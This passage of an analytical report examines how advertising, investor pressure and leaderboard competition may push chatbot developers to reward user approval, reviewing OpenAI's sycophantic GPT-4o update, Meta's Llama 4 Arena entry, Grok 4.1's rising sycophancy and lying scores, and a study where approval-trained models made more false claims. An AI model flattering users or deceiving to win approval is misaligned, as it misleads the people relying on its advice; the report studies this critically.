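OpenAI (2026) reported in an update on the test that, by late March, it had seen no effect on its measures of consumer trust and few people dismissing the ads. This is useful evidence that users tolerate the ads, but it can't show whether advertising will influence how the company trains the model, because users can't notice a change in a reward weight.

### The dispute over advertising

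Zoë Hitzig, who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models and on its safety policies, resigned on 9 February over the ads. She explained why in a New York Times essay headlined with the accusation that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she does not object to advertising itself and accepts that models are expensive to run.

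Users have told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what Hitzig calls an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She thinks that building advertising on it creates a serious risk of manipulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* covers her other objection. She accepts that OpenAI's principles may be good, but doubts that the company will keep them once it depends on the money.

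Hitzig's two greatest fears are a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free and one that benefits only the few who can pay. OpenAI's main defence of ads is that they keep ChatGPT available to people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig shares that concern, which makes her position harder to dismiss than a plain objection to ads. She looks for arrangements that would avoid both outcomes. One of her models is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their health data on an encrypted platform, decide case by case whether researchers may use it, and elect the ethics board that reviews requests. A cooperative like this could stop a company from using what people confide to sell things. It would do less to prevent flattery, because a chatbot can learn to flatter from ordinary ratings without access to an advertising profile.

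When Anthropic announced on 4 February that Claude would stay free of ads, it argued that even ads shown separately from the answers would create an incentive to optimise for how long people use Claude and how often they return. These measures can conflict with being helpful, because the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic also argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once a product has them.

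Anthropic gave up little by refusing ads. Its growth comes mostly from companies, and it promoted the decision in a Super Bowl campaign that implicitly contrasted Claude with rivals that carry ads. According to Emarketer's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat*, it also left open the possibility of revisiting the policy. Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and the argument fits the arithmetic above for time spent. It fits less well for return visits, because Anthropic also sells subscriptions, and a subscriber who stops returning will probably cancel. Refusing ads therefore removes only part of the incentive Anthropic describes.

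Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether it has kept its promise about time spent. The Advisor Perspectives column, written before the ads appeared, predicted that the company would honour its other pledges in the short term and that this one would be the hardest to keep. One point in OpenAI's favour is that it postponed its work on advertising in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. But a company that planned to sell more ads later would also postpone them to build a more popular product first.

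### Investors and the share-offering documents

OpenAI needs far more money than it earns. Internal forecasts suggested it would need about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Advertising at its post-holiday pace would supply 1.5% of that. Until OpenAI is profitable, investors have to cover its losses, and how much they will pay depends on the growth they expect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe enormous pressure to justify the company's valuation, which they gave as $500 billion in late 2025.

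Both the valuation and the pressure have since risen. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June 2026, when it filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. In September it sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that interest fell short and that by December the company had reduced its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Good news about its number of users would obviously be useful to a company trying to raise that money.

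MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that a listing would put more pressure on OpenAI to make money from its new ad business. That is plausible, but investors have not always got what they presumably wanted. In September, for example, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing while Altman warned about AI's safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

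OpenAI has not yet made its offering documents public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the June filing was confidential. American rules allow a company to submit a draft privately and publish it shortly before it markets the shares. When OpenAI publishes, the most useful figures for this question would be the split between subscription and advertising revenue, the share of subscribers who cancel, and any measure of use that it asks investors to judge it by. Companies often choose such a measure for their filings, which gives managers a reason to keep it rising.

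According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders will therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to chase engagement, though the founders could still decide to chase it themselves.

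### From an incentive to a training weight

OpenAI measured return visits, connected them with subscriptions, started a second business that depends on use, and in October 2025 gave staff a goal of 5% more daily users. These facts show that it had a financial incentive to bring users back, but not that anyone raised the weight on thumbs-up clicks, or kept it high, because of the money.

Advertising is an especially poor explanation for the flattery of April 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices since before its launch in May 2024, and ads did not appear in ChatGPT until early 2026. OpenAI did have subscriptions and a need for investment at the time, so a commercial explanation has to rely on those or on the expectation of future ads. If the four employees are right about daily returns, OpenAI came closest to letting a commercial measure determine the model's behavior when it released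 HH, but it was choosing between finished models then, not choosing training weights.

Anthropic's history is another reason for caution about attributing sycophancy to revenue. Claude 2 was sycophantic even though the company had no advertisers and only $41 million in revenue in 2023. Revenue might still explain why one company corrects sycophancy faster than another, but this would be hard to test because companies also differ in their models, users and training data.

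Direct proof would be a record of someone using a forecast of return visits or revenue to set a training weight. The closest public document is Altman's "code red" memo about user signals. He wrote it in response to competition from Google, and in it he also postponed work on advertising.

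## How competition raises the weight of user approval

Altman's December 2025 memo was OpenAI's second internal alarm about competition in about two months. In October, Nick Turley had declared a "code orange" in a message to all staff, four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

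OpenAI had used the same label that spring, when it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy. In between, it had released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. Many users had complained that the new model was cold. Google's image generator Nano Banana had gone viral, and the Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, according to Schechner and colleagues.

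Turley's remark about the safer model is more revealing than the 5% goal, because a company can raise daily use by making its chatbot faster or adding features, without changing how it trains the model. If the head of ChatGPT thought a less validating model was failing to connect, he probably also thought its restraint was losing OpenAI users. The employees did not say that he asked anyone to change a training weight.

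### The "code red" memo

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November, and it passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena. Two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also wanted to pause the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

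Schechner and colleagues report that Altman's top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". For example, he wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". He also wanted ChatGPT to rely more on personalisation. Personalisation can increase inappropriate agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they gave models a profile of the user.

The Journal interpreted the memo as an order to rely more on one-click feedback, and reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. "Better use" could also mean filtering out misleading clicks, which might make a model less flattering. But Altman's example of LM Arena favours the Journal's reading, because a model can only reach the top there by winning more votes.

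In reply, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, which she said allowed it to improve ChatGPT's "warmth without it becoming overly agreeable". This could be true even if OpenAI gave user signals more weight, provided that the other checks were strong enough. However, OpenAI also had some expert review in April, and it released HH despite the testers' doubts.

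The "code red" may also have been less dramatic than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared "code red" before when it wanted staff to concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" in an interview reported in Nolan's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (2025).

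OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 the week after the memo, so Altman's instructions could have had little effect on that model's training. Competition did affect the timetable. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve the model. User approval had also influenced GPT-5.2 before the memo. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it took account of users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

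These episodes are the clearest public evidence that rivalry changed OpenAI's priorities. Its leaders responded to losing ground by asking for more daily users and better use of user signals, but there is no public record of whether or how engineers then changed the training reward.

### LM Arena as an incentive

Altman's two requests fit together because LM Arena collects almost the same kind of judgement as OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI calculates a "win rate" for each model from its users' side-by-side choices, and LM Arena's visitors make similar choices without knowing which models wrote the answers. The leaderboard then turns the votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that reward models use, on a different scale. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to

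1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Companies advertise small leads. When Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it announced a "commanding margin" of 31 points over the best model from any other company. By the rating formula, a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of votes. Gemini 3 Pro launched with a rating of 1501, 18 points above Grok's 1483, which implies that it would win about 53% of votes against Grok. When the best models are this close, a minor change in how answers sound could decide which company can advertise first place.

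The leaderboard's operators have found that the style of answers affects the rankings. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, reported that the ranking changed when it was adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. In 2025 the operator, now called Arena, also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the adjusted ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

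A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points, more than three times the margin xAI advertised. A company probably couldn't gain that much just by telling its model to sound excited, because better answers may also tend to be more cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to make fun of them.

A cheerful answer can still tell someone that they are wrong, so these results are only indirect evidence about sycophancy. The votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed are more direct evidence. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one, by a margin of 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake and 16.3 points when the stakes were high. Among Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, the margin fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. A company that trains its model to win Arena votes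 may therefore make it more validating in the conversations where bad advice would do the user the most harm. Adjusting the ranking for tone and length would not fully remove this incentive, because a short, neutral answer can also agree with a user who is wrong.

Companies can also use the leaderboard to tune a model before publishing its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of two million contests, found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, and random error had moved each rating by about ten points, the top one would have appeared about 20 points better than it was. If they differed, private testing let Meta find out which one voters liked best, much as an A/B test does.

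Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena leaderboard. When the researchers raised the share of this data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a company can train for the leaderboard, though the test doesn't measure how much of the gain came from flattery, style or better answers to the kinds of questions visitors ask.

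Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena disputed some of their claims and said that it shows the best models more often, regardless of developer, to give visitors a better experience. Private testing is common. By the time LMArena raised money in 2025, it had counted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models.

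### Meta's Llama 4 entry

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised a rating of 1417, enough for second place, for an "experimental chat version". The version people could download was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when LM Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

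LM Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. It fell from second to fifth when LM Arena adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, so style explains some of its success, but probably not all.

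Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. His denial doesn't address the leaderboard complaint, because a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing their prompts. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

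The Llama 4 case shows that a leaderboard can lead a company to optimise a model for user approval even when no subscriptions depend on it. But Meta did not offer the version it optimised for LM Arena for download, so people who built products on Llama 4 got a model that had apparently been tuned less for votes. A high position on LM Arena is useful advertising, and a company may pursue it without tuning its actual product as heavily for approval.

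### A game between two companies

Suppose two chatbot companies each choose how much weight to give user approval. The payoffs below are invented and represent each company's profit between one model release and the next.

| | Rival keeps a low weight | Rival raises the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps a low weight | Both earn 10 | Company earns 6, rival earns 13 |
| Company raises the weight | Company earns 13, rival earns 6 | Both earn 8 |

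If the rival keeps a low weight on user approval, the company earns 13 by raising its own weight and 10 by keeping it low. If the rival raises its weight, the company earns 8 by doing the same and 6 by keeping its own low. The company earns more by raising the weight in both cases, and so does its rival, so both raise it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it low. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When both companies' models flatter users, neither company wins users from the other, but both have a less helpful model and a greater risk of scandal.

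The companies could do better if they expect to compete for many rounds and each holds back as long as the other does. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. A company that raises its weight gets 13 once and then 8 in every later round, so holding back is at least as profitable if

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 8δ / (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.6. Most companies value the next release more than that. But a company can't see its rival's training weights, and may take a while to work out why it is losing users. If this takes four rounds, δ must be at least 0.88, and a company that urgently needs to impress investors might not be that patient.

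The result reverses if enough users leave flattering products. Suppose a company that raises the weight it gives to user approval loses c in profit because some users get annoyed or stop trusting it.

| Loss from departing users (c) | Raise or hold back if the rival holds back | Raise or hold back if the rival raises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 or 10 | 8 or 6 | Both raise |
| 2.5 | 10.5 or 10 | 5.5 or 6 | One raises |
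| 4 | 9 or 10 | 4 or 6 | Neither raises |

When c is above 3, each company does better by limiting flattery, so competition keeps flattery down without any agreement or law. When c is between 2 and 3, a company gains from flattery only if its rival is candid, so the market ends up with one flattering product and one candid one. This might be close to what users want, given how much their tastes differ.

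Nobody has measured c for a real chatbot. If the four OpenAI employees are right that users returned more often to HH, c was small during that short test, though the company faced a public scandal afterward. The gain from raising the weight also depends on how high it already is, since the experiments on users' preferences found no clear sign that users want more flattery than today's chatbots give. The game may therefore be better at explaining how companies reached the present level than at predicting an endless race. That would fit the lack of a clear upward trend across the 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared.

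Some theorists are more optimistic about competition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who can consult several AI providers, each with its own aims. Under ideal conditions, competition gives the user nearly the best possible outcome even if no single provider shares the user's interests. It is enough, roughly, that some mixture of the providers' aims matches the user's interests. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), providers first commit to how their models will converse, and then each of many users chooses which one to consult. More providers make it easier to find a suitable mixture.

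Flattery is a hard case for this argument. A user can compare advice from a chatbot biased towards savings accounts with advice from one biased towards shares and arrive at something sensible. But if every chatbot is biased towards what the user already thinks, comparing them only makes the user more confident. More competitors help if at least one is candid and users recognise the value of candour in time to choose that chatbot.

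### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models are trained for competitive success. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate, or article. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a different life story, commented on the versions and chose one.

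The simpler training method taught the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. The second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained original on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

These are the results for the second method. A model with no advantage would win 50% of contests.

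| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although nobody had asked for them. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Populist rhetoric also became more common in the campaign statements, and the social media posts more often encouraged unsafe behaviour.

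The figures in the abstract make the effect look larger and neater than it was. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The other method's 14% rise was from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

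Lying also didn't always help the models win. With the simpler method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57%, but it won only 50.1% of contests. On social media, Llama won more often while spreading less false information. So some of the extra falsehoods may be a side effect of the training, and some of the gains clearly came from something other than lying, such as better writing.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by details such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more contests, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased. But the rate of false claims in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the effect depends partly on who is judging.

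The researchers checked one result with real people. Participants compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost the same as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans. It doesn't show that people prefer false claims, because participants chose between whole pitches, most of which contained no detected falsehood.

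The experiment has no companies in it, so it can't show how a market would behave. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return it, write an angry review or sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem. This could matter a lot in markets where buyers discover fabrication quickly. Users who get personal advice may never discover it, which would make them more like the simulated customers.

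The experiment's training method is relevant to chatbots because developers also train them to produce answers that people chose. The experiment adds some evidence that this training can make a model less honest even when its instructions require honesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found misbehaviour in models trained only to persuade, but reported that suitable safeguards could reduce it.

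### What rivals did

Among OpenAI's rivals, xAI came closest to repeating what happened with HH. For two weeks in November 2025, it gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users and ran blind side-by-side tests. Users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time, and xAI advertised both that result and the model's first place on LM Arena.

Grok 4.1 was also more sycophantic than Grok 4. On xAI's own test, the sycophancy rate rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers, The Decoder reported. For the version that answers immediately, it was 0.23, according to Gizmodo. On a separate honesty test, the rate of lying rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46, respectively, even though xAI (2025) wrote in the model's documentation that it had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that this training reduces deception.

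These figures don't prove that training for approval caused the increase, because xAI changed other things too. But unlike OpenAI when it released HH, xAI had a sycophancy test, and it published the worse score and released the model anyway. Testing for sycophancy is therefore not enough if a company won't hold back a model because of the result.

In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google promised a model "telling you what you need to hear, not just what you want to hear". The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro led LM Arena at the time. If Google's description is accurate, a company can win votes without more flattery, and OpenAI could have answered Gemini 3 with a better model instead of a more agreeable one. But the promise is advertising, so it is better evidence of what Google thinks customers want than of how its model behaves.

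Competition for business customers also discourages flattery, because these customers can check the work they pay for. By December 2025, Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients, according to Schechner and colleagues. OpenAI was therefore under pressure from two directions when Altman wrote his memo. Its executives hoped GPT-5.2 would appeal particularly to programmers and businesses, and Nolan reports that Lightcap spoke of getting more companies to adopt OpenAI's tools.

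xAI moved the same way in 2026. After it had become part of Musk's SpaceX, the combined business released Grok 4.5 in July and promoted it as a tool for coding and office work more than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". This is some evidence against a continuing race for consumers' approval, although a change in marketing says little about the weights used in training.

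Business customers' demand for accuracy helps ordinary users only if both groups get models trained the same way. A company could sell a candid model to programmers and train a more flattering one for its free app. Meta's two versions of Llama 4 show that companies can already produce a separate model for people who vote on answers.

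## What companies changed and which signals they kept

After OpenAI withdrew HH, it promised to be stricter about which models it releases and to change what it rewards in training. Outsiders can check some of the release promises by testing the models, but they can hardly check the training promises, because they can't tell from a finished model how much each reward signal counted in its training.

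### Stricter release decisions

In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' impressions or rough measurements even when the A/B test looked good. This rule could have made the testers' doubts enough to stop HH. But it doesn't change the reward, so a model can still learn from the same clicks, and someone then has to be willing to reject the result.

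On 15 April, ten days before it finished releasing HH, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that covers severe risks from its models. According to Georgetown Law, the update removed "mass manipulation" from the risks the company assesses before deployment. Mass manipulation is a different problem from flattering individual users, but both involve a model's influence on people, which tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons don't measure.

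OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early. Volunteers might well have noticed the problem with HH, since vocal users complained as soon as it came out. They would probably be less useful for finding harm to people in a mental health crisis, who are unlikely to sign up as testers.

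Outsiders can examine a published test score, but they have no public record of a blocked release unless the company announces it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (August 2025) reported that the new model gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of test prompts, down from 14.5%. OpenAI designed the test itself, and neither figure is the rate in ordinary use because the prompts were written to provoke sycophancy.

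Outside tests, which focused on mental health, support the broader claim that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but still responded poorly when users felt addicted to chatbots, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

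OpenAI's follow-through is easiest to trace on emotional reliance. In May 2025, the company admitted that its release process did not yet include its research on the subject. By October, it had built test sets for emotional reliance and mental health and used them to compare ChatGPT's default model from 15 August with an update launched on 3 October. Another language model judged whether each answer broke the company's rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18, and stated that it should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

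Such tests can find problems that average satisfaction hides. When OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, but far too small a share to change the average in an A/B test. A model can flatter someone without making them dependent, so OpenAI still needs a separate test for sycophancy.

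### Changes to the reward

In its first post about HH, OpenAI said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from gaining too much influence. OpenAI did not give a weight or explain how it measures long-term satisfaction in any of these statements.

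A reward for "long-term satisfaction" could end up rewarding retention, which is more closely tied to revenue than a thumbs-up is. Counting return visits is much easier than asking people weeks later whether advice had helped, and OpenAI already treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Measuring return visits might not have prevented the April mistake either. If the four OpenAI employees are right, people came back more often to HH, so it would have scored better on daily returns. Asking users about the chatbot after several weeks would miss harm elsewhere in their lives, such as the lower satisfaction with social interactions that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

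OpenAI said it trained GPT-5 on examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and taught it not to do so. This can reduce sycophancy without reducing the weight given to user approval.

Outsiders can't infer the method from the result, as the illustrative example at the beginning of this report shows. With half the weight on thumbs-up ratings, that model flattered users 62% of the time, and the developer could lower that figure in several ways.

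| Change | Weight on thumbs-up | Flattering answers before reinforcement learning | Flattering answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Subtract 0.1 from the reward for flattery | 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| Reduce the weight on thumbs-up | 0.3 | 50% | 29% |
| Train on counterexamples first | 0.5 | 20% | 29% |

Reducing the weight and training on counterexamples both bring flattery down to 29%, so testing the two finished models would give the same score. But only reducing the weight gives users' clicks less influence.

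The difference would appear if the developer optimised harder, for example if β, the strength of optimisation, were 20 instead of 10. With the reduced weight, the share of flattering answers would fall further, to 14%, because the candid answer has the higher total reward. With the counterexamples and the original weight, it would rise to 40%, because the flattering answer still has the higher total reward. A company that relies on counterexamples therefore has to keep testing as it changes its training, even after one model has scored well.

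Some of the changes OpenAI announced in August 2025 are much easier to check. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than decide for them, and anyone can test this by asking it such a question. Break reminders may shorten conversations, but long conversations on a flat subscription cost the company money, so the reminders are weak evidence that it would accept a loss of revenue.

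### GPT-5's router

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025. It combined a fast model for most questions with a slower one that reasoned at length about harder problems. A program called a router sent each question to one of them, based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including how often users preferred the responses, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

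OpenAI named user preferences as a training signal in the same announcement in which it advertised a less sycophantic model. Using them to train a router makes technical sense, because users know whether they have waited too long for a simple answer, and the company can't easily work that out from the text.

The router's influence on flattery is also limited, because it chooses a model but doesn't write the answer. Suppose the fast model flatters users in 10% of its answers and the reasoning model in 4%. If the router divides conversations equally, 7% of answers are flattering. If users' preferences lead it to send 80% of conversations to the fast model, the share rises to 8.8%. Routing alone can't raise the share above 10%, but training the models on a reward could.

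These figures are invented, and the actual gap was probably smaller. OpenAI reported sycophancy scores in its GPT-5 system card of 0.052 for the fast model and 0.040 for the reasoning model, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). The router could therefore increase flattery only slightly on average, though the effect may have been larger in personal conversations. Measured correctness can counteract a preference for flattery when a question has a right answer, but it is of little use when someone asks whether they were unfair to a friend.

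Model switching is harder to interpret. Someone might switch because an answer was wrong, took too long or had a tone they disliked. At launch, OpenAI said paying users could select the reasoning model manually, so the signal probably reflected subscribers' tastes more than free users'. The company planned to merge the two models eventually, which would make the router unnecessary but leave open whether to train the merged model on preference data.

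### The protest over GPT-5

OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 launch announcement that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction, but said the model's other improvements allowed it to cut sycophancy by more than half while keeping conversations useful. Some users disagreed, saying that the model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

OpenAI changed the model's manner and withdrew the old model at the same time, so the protest is an imperfect measure of demand for flattery. People who had built their work around GPT-4o might have objected to any sudden replacement. The following January, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and had also preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

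Days after the launch, Altman said OpenAI would keep GPT-4o available to paying users and watch how many of them used it. "ok, we hear you all on 4o", he wrote on Reddit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Limiting the old model to subscribers fits a commercial explanation, since subscribers could cancel, but it could also have helped cover the cost of running another model.

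This is fairly close to the test proposed at the start of this report, in which a company reduces the influence of user approval, loses users and still keeps the change. OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default despite the complaints, which is some evidence against the claim that it will always give users as flattering a model as they want. But it gave subscribers the old model back, and in October Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it lost any users because of the change in tone, so the test is incomplete.

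By mid-October, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. In his "code red" memo in December, Altman asked for better use of user signals. OpenAI has since said that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Making a model warmer doesn't have to make it more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style did not increase the influence of flattering advice. A friendly chatbot can still tell someone that they owe their sister an apology. But a thumbs-up doesn't show the developer whether the user liked the tone or the agreement. Running the August sycophancy test on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would help show whether OpenAI separated the two.

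### Selectable personalities

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users with conflicting tastes, and it proposed letting them choose. It launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. It later added choices such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

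A setting like this can change the answers one person receives without changing the reward used to train the model for everyone. People who find praise irritating can avoid it, and the company has less reason to make the default warmer after a protest. OpenAI said that the four original personalities met or exceeded its internal standard for reducing sycophancy. In its January 2026 announcement, it did not say the same of the Friendly style or the warmth control.

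The weakness of this approach is that people choose the personality themselves. Vulnerable people, like some of the Reddit users that Noshin and colleagues studied, may benefit from a gentler tone but may also be more likely to choose a setting that validates them too readily. Outsiders can test whether a personality does this by giving each one the same prompts, without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

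### GPT-4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that its newer models now had the improvements in personality and creative work that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not cite sycophancy as a reason.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, but the figure appears to cover all users. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Paying customers also had to select GPT-4o themselves, because it was no longer the default.

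It is also unclear how many people the figure represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant a share of its weekly users, who had reached 800 million by late 2025, the number would be about 800,000.

The remaining users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to make their own versions through OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers build products on the company's models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available in the API after it left ChatGPT.

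OpenAI gave in to the protest in August but not in February. By February it had a warmer replacement and few GPT-4o users, so it probably had little to lose by retiring the model. The February decision shows that intense attachment among a small group doesn't always determine what a company offers. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a model that large numbers of people wanted.

### What the five companies disclose

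OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives less information about user feedback than the company's post-mortem did more than a year earlier. Its section on data and training describes filtered datasets and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but doesn't mention thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices or return visits. The section doesn't list any reward signals, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped using these.

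The company's clearest promise about engagement is still the one it made when it announced advertising. That promise covers time spent but not ratings or return visits.

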